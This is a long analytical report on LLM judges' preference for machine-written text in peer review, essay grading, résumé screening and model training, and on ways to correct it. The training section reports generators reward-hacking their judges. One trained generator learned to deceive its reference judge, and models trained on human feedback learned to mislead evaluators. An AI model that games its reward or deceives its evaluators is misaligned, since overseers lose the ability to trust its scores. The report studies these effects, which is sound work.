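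The study covered 124 manuscripts with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with only the instructions that the human reviewers had received and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews in both presentation orders, and a win counted only if it held in both.

The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every measure King and Worthington used. Human editors and GPT-5.5 both ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on each aspect. Incorrect claims were about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews cited no fabricated sources.

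One objection is that GPT-5.5 was judging text written by another language model, Claude. The two models come from different companies, which guards against self-preference but not against a preference for machine text in general. King and Worthington cite *AI-AI Bias* on this point and ran several checks. In one, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and in another, they compared only reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead in both. In a further check, they also gave GPT-5.5 the manuscript, and it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

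In the most important check, three former editors of leading journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model. They picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. GPT-5.5's overall verdict favoured the AI review every time, so its machine-text preference measured against the editors is about 13 percentage points. This figure is very rough because it is based on only ten pairs, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 mostly favoured the AI reviews for reasons other than bias, at least by the standard of what editors prefer.

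Critics doubt that the editors were the right people to judge the reviews. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that they had not read the manuscripts as closely as an author or a reviewer would, so they couldn't judge the scientific depth of the comments. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been experts in the papers' fields. This concern is serious because a fluent, well-organised review could impress an editor and a language model for the same reason. The lower rate of incorrect claims suggests that the AI reviews were not merely fluent, though a comment can be accurate without being important.

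Erz also objects that a model produced the list of aspects on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and that nobody checked the list against one made by people. This objection seems to matter more for the results on individual aspects than for the overall ranking. He adds that the sample had few qualitative papers, although he credits King and Worthington with extensive robustness checks.

Other comparisons with human judges give mixed results. King and Worthington mention two from 2026. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know the source of each review rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. In a benchmark from CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), expert scientists judged each point in a review separately, which partly addresses the complaint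 about depth. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is a strong result, but far from Claude's near-total win with GPT-5.5 as the judge. These studies used different models, papers and human reviewers, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge alone.

Some of the AI reviews' advantage in other studies comes from making more points. In the ICLR experiment by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. GPT-5 raised far more of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted than a typical human reviewer did, but after adjusting for the number of points in each review, it did about as well as a person. Long reviews also create more work for authors, since journals usually require them to answer every comment. Li describes an AI review of more than 30 bullet points and notes that AAAI-26, where authors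 liked the AI reviews, did not require point-by-point replies.

King and Worthington did not test whether papers improved after an AI review or, as Turner also stresses, whether a model can decide what to publish. rapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper meets a journal's standard. The results on leniency and compressed scales concern the decision about what to publish, and a model that finds more real errors than a paid expert may still be unable to identify the best papers submitted to a conference.

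## Grading students and screening job applicants

Language models also score essays and job applications, where a few points can decide who gets a place or an interview. Few studies have compared how models and teachers mark human-written and AI-written essays. The evidence from hiring is more direct, but it comes from an experiment designed to measure self-preference.

### How machines grade essays

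Research on automated essay scoring, the use of software to mark essays, began in the 1960s. Traditional systems measure features of the writing and learn from human marks how much weight to give each one. One of them, e-rater, helps to score the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. It counts errors in grammar and punctuation and measures features such as word length and the number of sections in the argument. According to The Hechinger Report, older systems needed hundreds of human-graded essays for each question, and some gave high marks to nonsense with fancy vocabulary.

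A language model can grade essays from instructions alone. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested this on trial exams from Estonia. The official rubric has nine criteria, including argumentation and punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points. For each criterion, the model received the task, a description of each mark and the essay, then explained its reasoning and gave a mark. The nine marks added up to a total out of 27. Grading 781 essays this way with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

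*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that e-rater agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-4 did on GRE essays.

*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a bioinformatics course in which a language model's grades counted towards students' final grades unless a student asked for a human review. EU law treats AI grading of national exams as high-risk and requires human oversight, but that may be a weak safeguard. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which 1,300 teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if it was labelled as AI-generated.

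### Scores for human and AI-written work

Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the 12th-grade exam, then grade them with a strict version of the marking prompt. Nineteen got full marks and the other lost one point for spelling, for an average of 26.95 out of 27. The same grader gave the students' essays an average of 18.2, and human examiners gave them about 13.9.

No human marked the AI essays, so this apparently huge preference for machine text could instead reflect the essays' quality. The grader already gave students 4.3 points too many, so it favoured the AI essays only if examiners would have given them less than about 22.7. Examiners might have given them that much, because the model that wrote them had the marking criteria as writing advice and no time limit. GPT-4.1 was also marking its own work, so any favouritism could be self-preference.

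There is little other direct evidence on LLM graders. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which LLM graders rated GPT's text more favourably than human text. Fenollosa, a lecturer, describes a model that gave higher scores to reports obviously written with ChatGPT than to better ones by students. This is an anecdote, and it relies on Fenollosa's own judgement of which reports were better and who wrote them.

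In an older experiment, *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ten models wrote 200 essays each. GRE raters, who didn't know that AI had written the essays, and the automated scoring engine e-rater scored them from 0 to 6. E-rater's average was higher than the raters' for every model. GPT-4o's essays got 4.67 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater, while an early Llama model's got 1.82 and 4.04. Zhong and colleagues explain the gap by saying that e-rater's features work for human essays, but AI essays combine almost perfect language with shallow content. The results show a weakness in feature-based scoring that LLM graders may or may not share.

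The best recent comparison with human ratings uses a creativity test instead of essays. For *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) collected 4,813 suggestions for unusual uses of a shoe or a fork from 81 students and 81 separate GPT-4o chats. Two trained people, GPT-4o and two specialised scoring models (OCSAI and CLAUS) rated the originality of the suggestions from 1 to 5 without being told the source. The table splits the students into a more creative and a less creative half by each rater's own scores.

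| Source of the ideas | Human raters | OCSAI | CLAUS | GPT-4o as rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.99 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 3.49 |
| More creative students | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| Less creative students | 1.96 | 2.62 | 2.96 | 2.37 |

The human raters ranked GPT-4o's ideas between those of the two groups of students, while all three automatic raters ranked them first. Self-preference can't fully explain this, since CLAUS comes from an unrelated model. Elaboration is a more likely cause, because the machine's lead disappeared when the automatic raters were given only the core idea of each answer. However, Domanti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OCSAI still favoured machine ideas after a similar correction. The human ratings are also a coarse standard for comparison, since 94% of them were exactly 2.

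### What known grading errors imply

Studies without AI-written essays can also suggest which students would benefit from machine marking. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three used a narrower range of marks than human markers did. Work that the humans had scored below 50 out of 100 got about 12 points too many, and first-class work (70 or more) got about 12 too few. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports a similar pattern when ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays.

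The machine marks also depended more on the surface of the writing. Measures such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Essays with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, but sentence complexity had no relationship with human marks. Polishing an essay with AI could therefore raise its mark more with a machine marker than with a human one, although Corsi and colleagues didn't test this. Asking a second model to check the mark would help little, because the three models tended to make the same errors.

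Any bonus for style matters more when a machine grader compresses the range of marks. A 10-point difference between two assignments in human marks shrank to about 2.7 points in machine marks, so one extra machine mark for style could offset a quality difference of nearly four human marks.

A proper test would have students and several models answer the same questions, and would include student drafts that a model had polished. At least two teachers would mark every essay blind, and the LLM graders would come from different developers than the models that wrote the essays. The test should compare student and AI essays that received the same marks from teachers. Otherwise, as in peer review, a grader that marks weaker work too high and stronger work too low can appear to favour AI text. In Corsi and colleagues' data, work in the 50s got 2.9 points too many and work from 65 to 69 got 3.9 too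 few. If the AI essays fell in the lower range and the student essays in the upper one, those errors alone would create a false gap of 6.8 points.

Teachers should also mark language and content separately, because they too may be impressed by polished writing. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, humanities experts rated the language of ChatGPT's texts higher than that of medical students' texts.

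### The résumé experiment

In hiring, applicants use language models to write their résumés and employers use them to choose between applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when both use the same model. They took 2,245 real résumés in 24 occupations from a website, all from before most people had access to language models. Then they built a matched version of each:

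1. They removed the summary at the top of the résumé, where applicants describe themselves in a few sentences.
2. A model read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, close to the usual length of the human ones.
3. The same model saw the two summaries in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger candidate.

Self-preference here is the percentage of times the model chose its own summary minus the percentage of times it chose the human one. A score of 82% therefore means the model chose its own summary 91 times out of 100 and the human one 9 times.

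To control for quality, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusted for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The regression gives a coefficient β for being the judge's own text, which converts to:

self-preference at equal measured quality = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 82%. In another version of the experiment, the model only reworded the human summary, with instructions not to add or remove facts.

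| Judge | New summary, raw | New summary, after controls | Reworded summary, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 81.9% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5% | 71.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2% | −1.4% | −5.9% |

The often-quoted range of 67% to 82% covers GPT-4o mini and the five large models. All of them are now old.

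The reworded summaries are the fairer test because, in the main experiment, the model could take facts from anywhere in the résumé. In their own summary, one applicant asked for a customer service job and mentioned a "friendly and outgoing attitude", while GPT-4-turbo's version listed a degree, two languages and customer satisfaction ratings. A judge that sees only the summaries has good reason to choose GPT-4-turbo's. Rewording removes most of this advantage. GPT-4o's self-preference fell by 33 points, but the large models still strongly favoured their own versions.

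The regression can't fully control for quality, because tone and word counts don't measure how well a summary presents a candidate. Xu and colleagues therefore also paid 18 people to compare summaries, with three people for each pairing of writers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even when people preferred the human one. A judge that chooses its own text almost every time is bound to disagree with people in those cases, so to calculate the machine-text preference we would also need to know how often people preferred the machine summary overall.

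### Self-preference or machine text in general?

These percentages measure self-preference, because each judge compared human summaries only with its own. They don't show how GPT-4o would choose between a human summary and one by DeepSeek-V3.

Comparisons between models' summaries suggest that much of the effect is not specific to a judge's own text. After the quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own new summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek's, by 18. The two judges mostly agreed on which was better. Averaging each judge's preference for its own summaries cancels out this shared preference and leaves −3 points. The same calculation gives about +1 for GPT-4o and Llama, and +9 for DeepSeek and Llama. These figures are much smaller than the 72 to 82 points by which the same three judges favoured their own text over human text.

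The controls matter because the raw choices give averages from −6 to +31 points. Still, a judge that picks a rival model's summary over its own would probably also pick it over the human one. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence of a general preference for machine text, but it doesn't measure how large that preference is.

### From a preference to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in each of the 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice each, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge picked four of the ten entries for interview. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. They did 30 runs per occupation with each of three judges.

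Xu and colleagues report that applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was largest for sales and accounting jobs and smallest for agriculture and automotive jobs. These figures seem to be differences in percentage points, because the graph plots "AI%" minus "Human%". That would make the effect larger than "23% to 60% more likely" suggests. If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a 60-point gap means that AI summaries took 80% of the places and human ones 20%, a ratio of four to one. A 23-point gap means a ratio of 1.6 to one.

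Real applicant pools don't contain two copies of every candidate, and employers usually see more than a summary. The simulation shows how these judges behave in a competition, but it doesn't measure how many people have lost interviews.

### How a small advantage changes who gets in

Even a much smaller bias can matter when places are scarce. Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply, and half of them write their applications with AI. Without bias, their scores would follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, but the judge adds 3 points to every AI-written application.

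| Places | Unaided applicants admitted | AI-aided applicants admitted | Places lost by unaided applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 220 | 280 | 12% |
| 50 | 17 | 33 | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 38% |

The last column compares each result with an even split. The 3-point bonus is the same in every row, but it matters more when there are fewer places because a bell curve thins out quickly near the top. When half of the applicants get in, the cut-off is 61.5 and many people in both groups reach it. With 50 places, the cut-off is about 78, and the bonus nearly doubles an applicant's chance of reaching it.

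This gets worse if the judge also uses a narrower range of scores. If it halved the spread but still added 3 points for AI writing, applicants who wrote without AI would win only about 11 of the 50 places.

### Who loses

People who write without AI are the most clearly disadvantaged, whether they do so by choice, because of a rule or because they can't afford a good model. Some of their disadvantage would exist even without LLM judges. Xu and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hires.

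Judges that favour AI-generated text may put unaided writers at a further disadvantage by penalising informal or non-native English. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models marked essays down for both informal and non-native phrasing. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a model trained to grade 12,100 English-test essays scored writers with different first languages differently, even within the same proficiency band. Polishing an essay with AI might remove such a penalty, but it may break the exam's rules, and AI-text detectors sometimes flag work by students who didn't use AI.

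An applicant can also lose a place by using the wrong model, although this depends on the judge. In the raw choices, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summaries over Llama's about 84% of the time, whereas Llama picked the two almost equally often. Applicants rarely know which model an employer uses, so they can't reliably choose the right one.

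## What happens when a biased judge selects or trains a model

Examiners and employers use judges to assess existing texts, but AI developers also use them to decide what a model writes. A system can produce several drafts and keep the one the judge scores highest, or a developer can train the model to write text that scores higher. Either way, the judge's preference for machine style affects the text people read.

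### Choosing among drafts

The simplest selection method is best-of-n. The generator writes n drafts, the judge scores each one, and the system returns the draft with the top score. To see what a bias does here, treat the score as quality plus a bonus for machine style:

score = quality + 0.5 × (number of machine-style features)

The features could be stock phrases or any other habit of machine prose that the judge overrates. Here are five invented drafts:

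| Draft | Quality | Machine-style features | Bonus | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| E | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The judge picks D, which has a quality of 5. Choosing at random would be better, with an average quality of 6. With a slightly smaller bias of 0.4 points per feature, the judge would pick A, the best draft. With a bias above 1 point per feature, it would pick E, the worst.

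The harm also depends on how style varies between drafts. If all five had the same number of features, they would all get the same bonus and the best draft would still win. If the number varied but had nothing to do with quality, the bonus would act as noise, and selection would help less but still beat a random choice on average. Selection does worse than chance only when the more machine-like drafts are also clearly worse. If quality and bonus both follow bell curves, the condition is:

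variance of quality + covariance of quality and bonus < 0

Covariance is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. In the table, the variance is 2 and the covariance is −2.2, so the drafts barely meet the condition.

Writing more drafts doesn't always help. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under common conditions the true quality of the chosen draft either moves in one direction or changes direction once as the number of drafts grows. In practice it often rises and then falls, because with enough drafts the top score increasingly goes to one that the judge overrates. They compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

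### How well selection works in practice

Selection by a judge usually beats chance, but not always by much. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, and measured:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality)

A perfect judge has a recovery of 100%, a random judge has 0%, and GPT-5 had 21%. One reason is that GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, so the system often had to break ties at random. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

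For the five invented drafts, recovery is −50%. Landesberg's result shows that ordinary selection can do better, but models wrote all the answers in that study, so their style may have varied less than style does between human and machine text.

A small experiment on prose, described in the blog essay *On Slop*, had a much worse result. The author, who drafts posts with Claude, reduced an old paragraph to a list of its points. A model wrote five new versions from the list, and a model judge picked the best. The author thought the winner was worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human text with machine rewrites, the author then preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 5%. If there were no ties, that is a machine-text preference of +85 points.

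This result reflects one person's taste, so it is weak evidence of how other readers would choose. In a further blind test of 40 paragraphs, the same author chose between human originals and machine rewrites at about chance level, but recognised some of the originals. The rewrites were made using a fixed list of machine-style features and several narrow critics instead of a single overall judge.

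A judge's approval can also rise with almost no change in quality. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them. The model approved about 47% of programs chosen at random and 88% of those it picked as the best of 16. Of the randomly chosen programs, 27% passed the real tests, compared with 29% of the model's picks.

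### From selection to training

A judge used for selection can only pick from what the generator already writes, whereas training on the judge's scores changes what the generator writes. In one common method, the generator writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the judge scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

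The five drafts have an average score of 8.4, so training would push hardest towards D, which scored 0.6 above average. It would reinforce A and E, the best and worst drafts, equally. Overall, the generator would drift towards more machine-style features and lower quality. The changed generator would then write the next group of drafts, and the judge would again reward the features it overrates. Over hundreds of rounds, a modest bonus for these features can change a model's writing a lot.

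OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this in the company's own models, which developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets checked, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

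The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because developers reused the model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and learned the habit too. An LLM judge that overrates a style could cause the same kind of spread, though the reward in this case may not have come from one.

Some judges overrate literary-sounding text. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, asked GPT models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate variations on a plain passage about a man walking in the rain. The models consistently gave higher ratings to near-nonsense versions, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). Heilig warns that this kind of preference can pass from one model to the next when developers use models to judge each other.

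Training on creative writing can produce similar prose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the faults that its method learned to penalise. The first, at training step 10, was dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles. By step 85, the list included stories that invent a whole society as a metaphor for one emotional lesson.

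### Ordinary and reasoning judges as rewards

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tests judges whose scores are used as rewards in training. The team used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Ordinary judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first.

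The team then used each small judge's scores as the reward for training a generator for up to 1,200 steps. They tracked the generator's score from the small judge (the training score) and from the reference judge (the reference score) on 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge had learned what the reference judge scores highly, both scores should have risen.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the reference judge (100 = perfect) | Training score | Reference score |
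|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose | Fell |
| The same, given rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, not shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose | Rose |

With ordinary judges, most generators reached the maximum training score while their reference scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

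A judge's agreement with the reference judge before training poorly predicted the outcome. The ordinary judge with rubrics and the best reasoning judge agreed with it almost equally often, but training with them produced opposite results. The agreement test did not reveal this difference because it used answers from existing models, while training produces new kinds of answers and favours those that the small judge overrates.

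The rise in the last row is also misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama generator trained with a reasoning judge and found that it had learned to write text that deceived the reference judge instead of meeting the user's request. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions did not prevent this. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which the team had not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to a baseline model's answers about 90% of the time, which placed this small generator above Gemini 2.5.

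The study shows that training can exploit a judge's errors even when a second, stronger judge rates the trained model as better. It compared only machine-written answers, so it didn't measure a preference for machine text over human text.

Which kind of judge looks better may also depend on the reference judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that gave only an answer did better than reasoning judges as rewards for creative writing. But the reference judge also gave only an answer, so part of the advantage could come from shared tendencies. The generators' styles converged under both kinds of judge.

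### When the judge stops working as a measure

These problems are examples of circularity, which researchers have discussed mainly in relation to search engines and systems that write reports from retrieved documents. A judge may agree well with people on today's systems, but once developers tune their systems to score well with it, a high score partly reflects how closely a system matches the judge and is a worse guide to quality.

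Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this with systems entered in a 2024 search competition. An LLM judge called UMBRELA had ranked the systems much as human assessors did, disagreeing on about 8% of pairs among the top 60. Clarke and Dietz then used UMBRELA's verdicts to reorder every system's search results, and compared the systems again. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Among the top five systems, UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors.

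The reordering also improved the results by the assessors' standard. Tuning a system to a judge can therefore bring real gains while making the judge useless for measuring them.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system to exploit a particular judge. The judge checked whether each report contained key facts that human assessors had listed and whether its citations supported the text. The system used the judge's prompts to discard sentences that would fail. When the team also gave the system the assessors' list of facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on every measure.

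Dietz and colleagues don't regard these scores as real achievements. When they compared one such report with an ordinary one, they could not agree which had more relevant facts, although one team member found the tuned report's citations more faithful. Giving the system the exact list is an extreme case, but they argue developers could reach a similar result without cheating, because a model can often guess which facts a judge will look for.

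Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, calls the long-term result a "co-adaptation spiral":

1. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on current systems.
2. Developers build the judge into new systems because it improves them.
3. The new systems produce what the judge looks for, so its scores no longer separate them reliably by quality.
4. The scores still look good, so developers may adopt worse systems without noticing.

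Using several judges may not break this spiral. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that developers can train a system against a whole panel. Zhou tried this with school maths problems, using judges from three model families and rewarding only answers that all three accepted. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a fourth judge not used in training, it rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou had limited the generator's reasoning so that it often got the answer wrong. In a related test with normal reasoning, where most answers were right, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true accuracy by much less.

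Dietz proposes collecting fresh human judgments of the current systems in every development cycle and checking the judge against them. Old judgments are not enough, because they describe systems that developers have since replaced, and the judgments may have leaked into training data. The assessors should also produce material that a model can't easily guess, such as their own lists of key facts. Developers can still use LLM judges between these checks. The same check would also help when developers build rewards from expert writing or retrain the judge during training, since a generator may learn to exploit those judges too.

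Human judgments also have weaknesses. Zhou cites a 2025 study in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. A check that relied on lay readers could also miss a drift towards machine style that experts would notice.

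## Corrections that leave the judge unchanged

Most people who use an LLM judge can't retrain it, because the developer runs the model and sells access to it. They can still reword the prompt, choose other judges, edit the texts before judging or adjust the results afterwards. With an open model, they can also change its activations while it runs. Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on self-preference or on specific weaknesses such as a bias towards formatting, so the results are only indirect evidence about a preference for machine text over human text.

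### Warnings and better prompts

The simplest correction is to tell the judge about its bias. *Breaking the Mirror* tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The prompt explained that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, and instructed the model to watch for this but still pick its own summary if it was objectively better. The test focused on cases where Llama had picked its own summary but a panel of three other models preferred GPT-3.5's. The warning changed none of these choices. The exception for objectively better summaries may partly explain this, since a biased judge presumably already rates its own summary as better. The test covered only one small model and one wording, so other warnings might work.

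A prompt can also ask for more careful work. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine prompting and voting strategies across five judges. The main test used 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human votes. These are the rates at which each judge agreed with the human verdict:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Both orders | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
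| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |

With 20 comparisons against the plain prompt, a few could look significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, three gains remain significant in the paper's main regression: the combined prompt for Claude and for Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude. In a simpler test on the same data, only the two combined-prompt gains remain significant, which is probably why the paper gives both counts.

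Some of the improvement comes from Flash calling more ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Flash called 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined one, which reports a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders conflict. On a second benchmark, where one answer in each pair was clearly better, judging in both orders lowered all five judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points.

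Agreeing with people more often didn't make the judges less biased about style. Soumik also gave them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). Style bias is the share of pairs where the judge chose Markdown minus the share where it chose prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias, which Soumik measured with pairs of identical answers, never exceeded 0.04.

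Two people who judged 30 of the style pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, equivalent to a score of 0.14. This is a weak baseline, because one of them was Soumik and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49. With the combined prompt, which improved Claude's agreement with people the most, the bias was 0.73.

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. Yang and colleagues found that asking the judge for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

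### Rubrics and separate criteria

A rubric should leave less room for taste, but the judge still has to decide whether the text meets each criterion. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on criteria that software can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas. Eleven of the 12 judges were more likely to pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's much larger bias on program code also appeared with objective criteria.

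On the instruction-following test, self-preference was much weaker with a rubric than in pairwise judgments, but about the same as when the judge gave each text a single score. Subjective criteria allowed more bias. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, with a panel's verdicts as the reference, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general strictness would predict, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. Criteria that concern communication or emergency referrals, or that describe a fault, were especially prone to this bias.

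Pombal and colleagues also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias on the instruction-following test. Another precaution, described in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), is to write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, so that the judge can't change its criteria to suit a particular pair.

Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. They tried this on four models that strongly favoured their own answers over others of equal quality. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. But self-preference fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20% in the other three.

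Neither method is sure to work against a general preference for machine text. If fluent prose makes an answer seem clearer, deeper and more logical, the separate choices will all favour it. In Meta's test with research papers, the machine version won every time under model-written rubrics, which is one reason to derive criteria from expert writing instead.

### Choosing a different judge

Using a stronger judge doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues gave each of their 20 models 100 pairs in which one answer was much better than the other. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. On pairs of equal quality, six of these 13 favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the better answer most often (87% of the time) but also favoured its own answers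 the most. Models that wrote better answers weren't consistently fairer judges either.

Another option is to use a judge from a different family than the generator. This removes self-preference and most favouritism towards related models. Such favouritism can matter a lot in a close ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own family by an average of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard.

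Using a judge from an unrelated model family does little about a preference that all families share. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of *AI-AI Bias*, the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Even the least biased judge would differ from people by 41 percentage points. Employers and teachers also rarely know which model an applicant or student used, so they can't be sure of picking an unrelated judge.

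### Why panels help with some biases and not others

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually from different families. Suppose every judge has the same general preference for machine text, and one of them also has an extra preference for its own text. When the panel judges that model's text, its average preference is:

panel's preference = shared preference + (extra preference for own text ÷ number of judges)

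Żatuchin estimated the extra preference at 1.9 points. A panel of five judges would reduce that to about 0.4, but it would cause almost no change in the 41- to 59-point gap between the judges and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

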